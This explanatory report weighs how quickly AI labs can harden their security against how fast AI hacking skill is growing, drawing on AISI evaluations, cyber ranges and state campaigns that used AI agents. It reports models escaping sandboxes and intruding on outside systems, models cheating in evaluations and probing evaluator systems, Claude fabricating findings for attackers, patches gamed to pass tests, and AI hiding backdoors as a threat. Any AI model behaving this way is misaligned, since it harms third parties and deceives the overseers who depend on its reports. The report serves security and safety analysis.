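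Some maintainers have found the reports less useful than the 94.2% suggests. Flaws count as valid in that figure even if they were already known or the maintainer does not intend to fix them. By early November the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 reports from Anthropic. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Of the flaws that had ratings from both Claude and maintainers in the ledger in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as critical or high severity, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

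Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had much better results with its own code. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of them for a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Mozilla's system makes the model demonstrate each bug with a working test case, which removes most false reports before an engineer reads them. Even so, more than 100 people contributed code, and the team worked long days.

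Like Mozilla, a lab can order its own engineers to fix the code it writes. But it also depends on operating systems, firmware and cloud software from other organisations, and for those it has to wait for a fix or, if it has access to the code, write one itself. Glasswing's public numbers may be too pessimistic, because they leave out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

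AI could remove more of the bottleneck if it wrote reliable fixes. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious real-world flaws. A fix counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked only some of the known exploits, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The flaws were unusually complex and some of the prompts contained wrong information, so the models would probably do better on ordinary bugs. But a bad fix can be worse for a lab than a late one, because people stop looking at a flaw they believe is fixed.

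### Rewriting code and proving it correct

Rewriting software in a safer language can remove a whole class of flaws at once. Many serious flaws occur because the C programming language lets programs read or write memory they shouldn't. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors except in sections that the programmer marks as "unsafe". *ENCRUST* (Sim, 2026) used AI to translate 15 C programs and libraries, totaling 197,706 lines, into Rust. The translations passed all their tests and had substantially fewer unsafe constructs.

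Those tests show only that the new code behaves correctly on the inputs tested. All 15 programs together also come to only about 0.02% of a billion lines, and Nevo puts the largest codebases at leading labs at up to billions of lines. A lab would have to choose which parts to rewrite, starting with those that handle the weights or face the outside world.

Proofs give a stronger guarantee, and AI is well suited to writing them because a separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if the model makes a mistake. In February, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) described how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developed a proof that part of a compiler works correctly. The researchers gave it high-level guidance and rarely had to explain the reasoning. In May, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus,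 Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) described applying AI to cryptographic code already in production.

In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that ordinary coding agents did better at such work than the specially built AI systems researchers had long assumed it needed. By September, many Claude Code agents were working in parallel on proofs for xv6, a small teaching operating system (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

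There is less evidence about how much time this saves. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, proving a new cryptographic protocol correct took one to two times as long as writing the paper describing the protocol, and uncovered a bug. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a more relevant test now under way, a RAND-funded attempt to verify the roughly 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up connections in WireGuard, which encrypts traffic between computers. The project aims to do in days or weeks work that would normally take person-years, but it has announced no result.

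A proof covers only the code and properties that people chose to verify. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a library of verified cryptographic code that produced different keys from the same input on different machines. The bug was in an unverified part that the library used only on some processors. A lab that verifies its approval software still has to trust the chips that run it and the people who approve requests.

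### Testing defences

Anthropic had planned to build a world-class internal red team by January 2027. A red team attacks its own organisation's defences to find weak points. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had already met its goal with an automated system. It compared the system with participants in its bug bounties between 20 April and 11 September, who had tried to get past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons.

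The comparison used eight questions and three generations of filter, making 24 pairs. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. Anthropic judged its own system, and the 24 results are not independent because each question was used three times. Still, such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck.

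The system attacked misuse filters, though, rather than networks. A filter replies almost at once, and an attacker can try thousands of wordings without breaking anything. A lab could test copies of its login system, sandboxes and approval software in much the same way, perhaps overnight after every change. Anthropic already has its models probe the sandboxes in which it trains and tests AI. A live network is harder to test because a failed attack may crash something that people are using. No automated system can find out whether a technician would take a bribe, so the quarterly exercises that Nevo proposes would include physical intrusion and deceiving employees.

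Testing can also show a lab which defences are worth extending. In Mozilla's logs, the AI repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that earlier researchers had used. Mozilla had already closed that route with a single design change instead of fixing each bug separately, and every attempt failed.

### Design, configuration and documentation

A lab can change its configuration quickly if it makes this a priority. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences, which its security team led in early April 2026. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity and cut the number of accounts with standing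 access to the weights. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

Anthropic does not say how much of this work AI did. If AI agents could do most of it, a lab would not have to choose between security and new products, and would presumably do the security work sooner and more often. AI could also draft network designs, supplier inventories and documents for auditors. This would probably save time, since the work is mostly writing and analysis, but somebody would still have to check the drafts and take responsibility for them.

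AI helps much less with work that can't be done entirely on a computer. It might reduce the time needed to design a chip or a shielded room, but a factory still has to make the chip and builders still have to build the room. Someone vetting a job candidate still has to reach references and wait for records. A supplier's lawyers may take months to accept new security terms, even if an AI drafts them quickly.

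### How far a programme can shrink

Suppose a security programme needs 12 months of software work and 18 months of building and vetting. If the lab does one after the other, the programme takes 30 months. If AI makes the software work five times faster, that work takes 2.4 months and the programme takes 20.4 months. But if the lab does both at the same time, the programme takes 18 months with or without AI, because the software work finishes first either way.

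Most programmes would fall between these two cases. Engineers can write much of the software during construction, but they can't finish configuring and testing it until the machines are in place. The middle column shows the result if half the software work has to wait.

| Speed of software work | Software first, then building | Half the software work waits for the building | Software and building at the same time |
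|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 30 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| 2 times faster | 24 months | 21 months | 18 months |
| 5 times faster | 20.4 months | 19.2 months | 18 months |
| 10 times faster | 19.2 months | 18.6 months | 18 months |
| Instant | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

A lab that now does everything in sequence would save more time by starting construction immediately (12 months) than by using AI to do its software work five times faster (9.6 months). Beyond that fivefold speedup, better AI would save little more time.

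The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up all the software work equally, which Glasswing gives good reason to doubt. If finding flaws takes 3 of the 12 months and AI makes only that part ten times faster, the software work would still take 9.3 months, and the sequential programme would shrink from 30 months to 27.3.

### From SL3 to SL5 in a year

The AI 2027 scenario has its leading lab go from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months, with help from the government and superhuman AI. Dean based this figure on the small online poll in January 2025, not on a list of tasks. The poll's ten participants gave a 32.8% chance that the government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months if it learned that China had stolen a model with a perfect Cybench score. Dean instead estimated 12 months.

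The critical path set out earlier starts in January 2027 with six months of design, followed by 30 months for new chips and six for activation, and ends in June 2030. Making the design work five times faster would move the end to early February 2030. If the chips also arrived in half the time, the building, which takes 24 months, would hold up activation, and the lab would finish in August 2029, still more than two and a half years after the start. For a whole training effort, a one-year jump therefore seems realistic only if the lab has already done most of the slow work.

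A faster jump in security is most plausible at a site that only runs finished models. RAND's design for such a site has less software that must be trusted, and its critical parts are small. AI-written proofs are most promising for small components like these, and the proofs stay valid because the software doesn't change.

In the earlier example, a site like this took two years, with a year of design and prototyping, six months fitting out an approved building and six months of activation. If AI made design and prototyping five times faster, these steps would take 14.4 months. But vetting takes 18 months and has to finish before activation can start, so the lab would still need two years.

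AI could help by reducing the number of people who need access. In Dean's forecast, the leading lab cuts the staff with access to its most sensitive research from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 100 a year later, as AI takes over their work. If a lab needed few enough people at its inference site to vet them in about eight months, the site would be ready after 14.4 months. If activation took only three months, as the SL5 Task Force has suggested it might, the site would be ready after 11.4 months. A lab that already has a suitable building and chips could therefore have a site ready to run a finished model within a year.

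A smaller staff also means fewer potential spies. Dean assumes that at the peak about 1% of the lab's staff with privileged access are passing secrets to China. At that rate, 2,000 people would include about 20 spies, and 100 people would include about one. If each person independently had a 1% chance of being a spy, a group of 100 would have only a 37% chance of including none (0.99^100). Dean's forecast of no spies by December 2027 therefore depends on better screening and surveillance as well as a smaller staff.

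### AI agents with access to the systems they secure

An AI agent that replaces a vetted engineer needs much of that engineer's access. It may have to read source code, change permissions and restart machines. An attacker who took control of the agent could do the same, and a mistake by the agent could create a vulnerability that nobody notices. Anthropic decided on its April effort partly because its use of agents had outgrown its traditional access controls and monitoring. Besides theft by outsiders, it now lists its own models hacking their way out of its systems as a danger.

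In July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment and intruded on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*. A lab that takes that long to recognise its own agents' activity might struggle to spot an attacker using those agents.

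Incidents like these also cause delays. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had got into real computer systems because an outside tester had left internet access open by mistake. In response, Anthropic paused some cybersecurity evaluations, as well as its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built better monitoring. It now has software that can block an agent's attempt to break out before it runs.

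Dean raises the harder problem that a highly capable AI with its own aims could hide backdoors in the security code it writes. By then, AI might be writing most of that code. Checked proofs would help for small components, if people had written or carefully read the specification. For everything else, a lab could have agents work on copies of its systems that contain no weights, and let people decide which changes to adopt. That would be much safer but would bring back the human review that has slowed Glasswing.

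## Controlled tests of AI attack skill

AI may save a lab some months of security work, but attackers' AI also improves during those months. The best measurements of how fast it improves come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested AI models' hacking skill since 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in 2023 could do tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience in security. In 2025, models began to complete expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years' experience.

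AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding at expert-level tasks 73% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a comparison in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but it also suggests that frontier models in general had become better at hacking, since two companies reached the same level in the same month.

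### Skill measured in hours of expert work

AISI also estimates time horizons, because a success rate doesn't show how long a job a model can do alone. It starts with a suite of self-contained hacking exercises, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The length of each exercise is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The model then attempts every exercise with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

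Models succeed less often as the exercises get longer. AISI fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, or sometimes 50%. A simple curve of this type is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where p is the chance of success at an exercise of length t, h is the time horizon at 50% success, and k sets how steeply success falls as exercises get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at half of four-hour exercises and 80% of one-hour exercises. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success.

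AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% success, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer).

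The February estimate rests on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months. Similar tests of software engineering by METR, a non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. This agreement is reassuring, although software engineering is a broader skill than hacking.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI can't measure exactly how far above, because it has only six exercises of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

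It was also unclear whether these two models marked a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Later evidence from Anthropic favours a jump, though only indirectly, because it comes from an index of general ability rather than hacking. On that index, the models after Mythos Preview improved at the old pace from a higher starting point. The difference matters for a lab's plans because a single jump brings every later milestone forward by a fixed amount. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, for example, a fourfold jump saves attackers 9.4 months in total, whereas a faster trend would save them more time every year.

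### How the token limit hides skill

The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes old and new models comparable, but it is very low, about $2 of computing at the price of Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found in mid-2026 that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

The low limit also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released in the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An AI agent needs thousands of tokens for an exercise that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest exercises first, whereas a state trying to steal a frontier model would have no reason to stop at $2.

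### What two years of growth would mean

In the earlier example, a lab that wanted to run a finished model at SL5 needed two years to prepare the site. The table shows how much time horizons would grow over those two years. The last row is a rough conversion of the steeper trend at 50 million tokens.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months | A 2-hour time horizon after 24 months |
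|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 16 hours |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 5.9-fold | 34-fold | 69 hours |
| 2.9 months | 4.7 ÷ 1.6 | 17-fold | 290-fold | 580 hours |

Even on the slowest trend, a lab that plans its defences against today's AI would face AI with a time horizon eight times as long when the site opens. The gap between 8 times and 34 times is large, given that AISI's two estimates are only three months apart.

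The table does not forecast when AI will breach a lab. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and hours of work do not translate directly into break-ins. An attacker also doesn't need one AI to do a whole operation alone. A team can split the work into thousands of shorter tasks, run many of them at once and leave the hardest to people. Labs may therefore have less time than they would if one AI had to do it all. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, takes roughly 200,000 hours. If time horizons double every 4.7 months from 2 hours in mid-2026, they would not reach that length until about the start of 2033.

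The exercises all have solutions, and the AI can make mistakes without anyone cutting off its access, so a 69-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that an AI could break into every company that a human expert could breach in 69 hours.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether AI models can do this, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for the attacker to find. The best known is "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts inside the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the route as 32 steps, including scouting the network, stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a human expert would need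 about 20 hours.

Stealing weights would involve many of the same steps, but this range doesn't test whether a model could get several terabytes past a limit on outgoing traffic.

AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The table gives the results that AISI published between April and July 2026. Each model had up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

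| Published | Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No |
| June | Claude Mythos 5, early versions | 6 of 10 | No |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | – |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". Its first version got through 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got through 16. The first version completed all the steps three times, and a later version did so six times. Two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time, but the later version also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, so it probably was better. If so, a model can become noticeably more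 dangerous between public releases.

Mythos 5 did no better than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, according to the AISI results that Anthropic published in June. It matched the earlier model on "The Last Ones" but reached only two of the seven milestones in "Cooling Tower".

AISI also tried Mythos 5 on "Doing Life", a new 23-step range that resembles "The Last Ones" but has basic defences. Every machine runs antivirus software, old and insecure network protocols are off, and machines must sign their traffic so that an attacker can't alter it on the way. By June no model AISI had tested had completed the range, although some had reached step 21. These ordinary precautions were barely enough to stop the best models, but no security staff were watching the network or responding to the attack, as they would at a lab.

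### Results from later in 2026

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The security testing firm Irregular avoids this problem in its FrontierCyber tests by giving models current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

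Astra also improved at long attacks. Its average success rate on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete multi-stage operations, was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on it, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

Astra was hardly better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded at 52% of Irregular's evasion exercises, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had a perfect average on the exercises in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. These results fit Maschmeyer's view that AI is poor at deception. They are the most encouraging results in these tests for a lab with good monitoring.

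OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August and later rated the model Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI responded with measures including stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints, which should also make the model harder to steal. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true, depending on how each organisation distinguishes a well-protected system from a hardened one.

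Anthropic's tests show a similar improvement in writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of software. In one test, the model receives a set of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and must turn one into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. By September, Mythos 5.1 had reached 98%, according to Anthropic. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would also have to escape. In a separate test of finding new flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 crashed 78.7% of targets, slightly fewer than Mythos 5 did (80.0%). Models may therefore have improved faster recently at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

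### How soon anyone can download these skills

A foreign state cannot count on using Mythos Preview or Astra, because their owners control access. But it can download an open-weight model and run it where nobody else can monitor it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

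The size of the gap depends on the test. On the short exercises, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models four months older. On "The Last Ones", it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind has a time horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter. Four to seven months is a small advantage for a lab whose security programme will take years.

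The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reports that the model completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It never gained full control when given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, while the best models did so for 20 of them on average. A state using Kimi K3 could therefore automate attacks on small, badly protected networks, but it would get much less help against a lab that keeps its software up to date. AISI cautions that the gap it measured does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

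Money is unlikely to limit such attacks. AISI estimates that a full attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The $10 million budget of an OC4 operation would pay for more than 200,000 attempts with GLM-5.2. Repeated attempts on a live network would alert its defenders, so a state would get the most from cheap attempts by practising on copies of the software a lab uses.

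### Where the tests mislead

Several features of the ranges make AI look more dangerous to a lab than it is. AISI gives the model a goal and access to the network, but a real attacker would have to get in first. This difference matters less for a state that already has access through a bribed employee or a tampered device. Each range also contains a complete route to the goal, made of common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. A well-run lab might have no such route.

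The lack of defenders probably inflates the results most. The ranges may record alerts, but nobody acts on them, so a noisy attack scores as well as a quiet one. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", an attacker would avoid being stopped only 19% of the time (0.95^32), and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. A model that tried to stay hidden might do better, but Irregular's evasion results suggest that models are not yet good at this.

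Tests of exploit writing often supply the source code of the software under attack. This overstates the danger to a lab's private software, which outsiders can't read, but not to the open-source software that labs also use. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the security firm XBOW found Mythos Preview especially good at reading code. Yet the model's performance fell more when XBOW removed access to the running system than when it removed the code. An attacker can practice on a private copy of a commercial product, but can't easily copy a lab's internal network.

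Cheating can also inflate scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the test software. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reads the transcripts behind its published scores and believes that no successful cheating has affected them. But some of what AISI counts as cheating could help a real attacker, who doesn't have to follow the test's rules. When AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible exercise, for example, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

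Other features of these tests make AI look less capable than it is. AISI expects models to do better on its ranges with more than 100 million tokens, and its agents use simple software to run commands and read the results. Once a model succeeds at nearly everything in a test, its score is only a lower limit on its skill. The six longest exercises in AISI's suite can no longer distinguish Mythos Preview from a model ten times better.

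The human times could be too long or too short, because experts work at different speeds and AISI has timed only a few of them on the longest exercises. If those exercises take half as long as AISI thinks, it has overstated the time horizons of the best models.

The tests also make the AI work alone, which understates what a state could do with it. The offence date depends on a state using AI, and a state has people who can supply stolen passwords, choose the next machine to attack and take over when the AI gets stuck. A model that stops at step 21 of 23 has done most of the work for such a team.

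## Recorded attacks in which states used AI

States have used AI agents to break into companies and government agencies since at least September 2025. None of the known cases involved a frontier model's weights, and most relied on ordinary weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. But these cases show how soon attackers start using a new AI capability, which tests on simulated networks can't measure.

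### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

The best-documented case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. It spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

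Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the main steps and decided which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The group mostly used hacking tools that anyone can download, so AI contributed labour more than new techniques.

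If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. At the upper end, ten people could do the work of a hundred, which is the difference in team size between RAND's OC3 and OC4 attackers. This estimate is probably too high, because it counts all of the AI's work as useful. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

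The AI was also weak by current standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out about two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success in AISI's tests. The group's software kept models of that generation working for several hours at a time by splitting each intrusion into small tasks.

Outsiders have little evidence to check this account against. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. It also did not give the number of successful intrusions. If "a handful" means three to five, the group got into 10–17% of its targets. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, attributes this one more cautiously to a "likely China nexus" group, and Anthropic later called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

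Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story because it sells AI and recommends it for cyber defence. However, it also admitted that a foreign group had used its product to break into companies, and that the product had made things up. It therefore seems unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaign, but the 80–90% figure and the link to the Chinese state depend on its own account.

### Wider use in 2026

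Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that by September 2026 this way of working had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". In most of the hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack. This time Anthropic published technical traces for several of the groups.

One of them was a Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the product's design, parts and suppliers. This is the closest of these cases to weight theft, because the group wanted a company's technology and not just its correspondence.

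The group also used AI to monitor whether security products recognised its malware, and to rewrite the malware until they didn't. An attacker can test malware in private against a commercial product but not against a lab's security staff, which would explain why this case seems to conflict with Irregular's evasion results. The case is a reason for labs to rely less on products that recognise known malware and more on limiting what any program can do.

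The group compromised at least three companies that run hotel WiFi and used them to reach guests with ties to Ukraine. Microsoft published its own report on this technique in July 2026, so this part of Anthropic's account has some outside support. A state could reach a lab's employees the same way when they travel and use networks the lab doesn't control.

A second espionage operation shows how hard it can be to tell who works for a state. Anthropic traced it to Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, including two undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations and had AI search around the clock for flaws in security products. One of their automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The material they collected matched the Chinese state's intelligence priorities, but they concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which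 would be odd for a foreign intelligence service. They may have been contractors, students building a reputation, or both.

If students can stockpile zero-days with a commercial AI model, a lab at SL3 can no longer assume that only a few intelligence services have a stockpile. Of the dozen possible flaws, the group confirmed several in its own test environment.

Anthropic found criminals and activists using the same methods. One French-speaking hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, including political parties, media organisations and think tanks. That is a higher success rate than the suspected Chinese group's in 2025, but the targets were probably much easier.

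### Cases that other investigators found

Governments and security firms have reported similar attacks without relying on Anthropic's data. In June 2026, researchers at Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held attackers' logs and stolen source code. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used Claude Code and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. They took employee data from a Thai government system, breached an Afghan government complaints system, and had begun scouting targets in the United States.

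In July, hackers used AI agents to attack Taiwan's government. Over four days the agents mapped 21 systems, cracked 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records, according to the Israeli firm Dream, whose findings appear in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The hackers built their system from open-source agents, and TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that the attack involved eight AI models.

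Some experts called the hacking campaign against Taiwan the first fully autonomous attack on a government, but Taiwan's digital ministry said it combined conventional hacking with AI agents. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the ministry also said the agencies had successfully "handled" the attacks. Experts suspect that the attackers were Chinese, but neither Dream nor the ministry has confirmed this.

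Some groups still use AI in a more limited way. *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware* (Greig, 2026) describes a nearly year-long campaign in which suspected Chinese hackers used AI to help develop their malware, then delivered it in ordinary email attachments. It took the security firm Bitdefender months of investigation to uncover the campaign.

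The most serious reported case came to light on 4 December 2026. American officials told the New York Times that they suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). China routinely denies such accusations. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) adds that the targets included the FBI's national crime database and an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information.

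The breached systems may have been less hardened than one would expect of the CIA and FBI. An unclassified system has weaker protection than a classified one, and thousands of police forces need access to the crime database. It is also unclear how far the hackers got or what they took, according to *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

Artex shows how quickly attackers adopt a public tool. A Chinese engineer released it in summer 2026 to help organisations test their own defences, and within about six months hackers had used it against federal agencies. The engineer withdrew it on 8 October, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition remain in use.

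### Four routes to American capabilities

None of these cases involved a state using the best hacking AI in existence. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, only with its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The access lag is the time between an American lab having a capability and a foreign state being able to use it. This lag delays the offence date, but a state can shorten it in four ways.

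A state can use **national models**, made by companies in its own country. This works best for China, which has several strong AI companies. The Russian group used Claude, which suggests it had no equally good domestic model. A government might also get a model before its release, or a version with fewer restrictions, though there is no public evidence that China has done this.

**Open-weight models** are available to any state with enough computing power to run them, and their built-in safeguards have proved weak. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and simulated attacks.

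**Paid accounts** give a state access to an American model as soon as it goes on sale, if the state can hide who is using it. The main obstacles are the company's safeguards and monitoring, which are stricter for the strongest models. Governments can also restrict access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an American order of 12 June 2026 that required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily disabled both models for everyone. A state could still get around a licence rule like this by using an American citizen's account.

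**Stolen credentials** let an attacker use a model in someone else's name. In most cases these are API keys, the codes that let a customer's software call a model. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, and traffic from the keys' legitimate owners helped hide the activity. Stolen credentials can also give access to a model that a company has decided not to release, as when contractors reached Mythos Preview. But a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, failed every time.

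### How long the access lag is

The open-weight route is the easiest to measure. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models lag behind the leading models by four to seven months. Barry reached a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by placing the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill.

Open-weight models now seem to have made the same jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which have stronger defences than the earlier ones. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became available in November, a gap of about five months. The gap is seven months if counted from Mythos Preview, which did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's older ranges.

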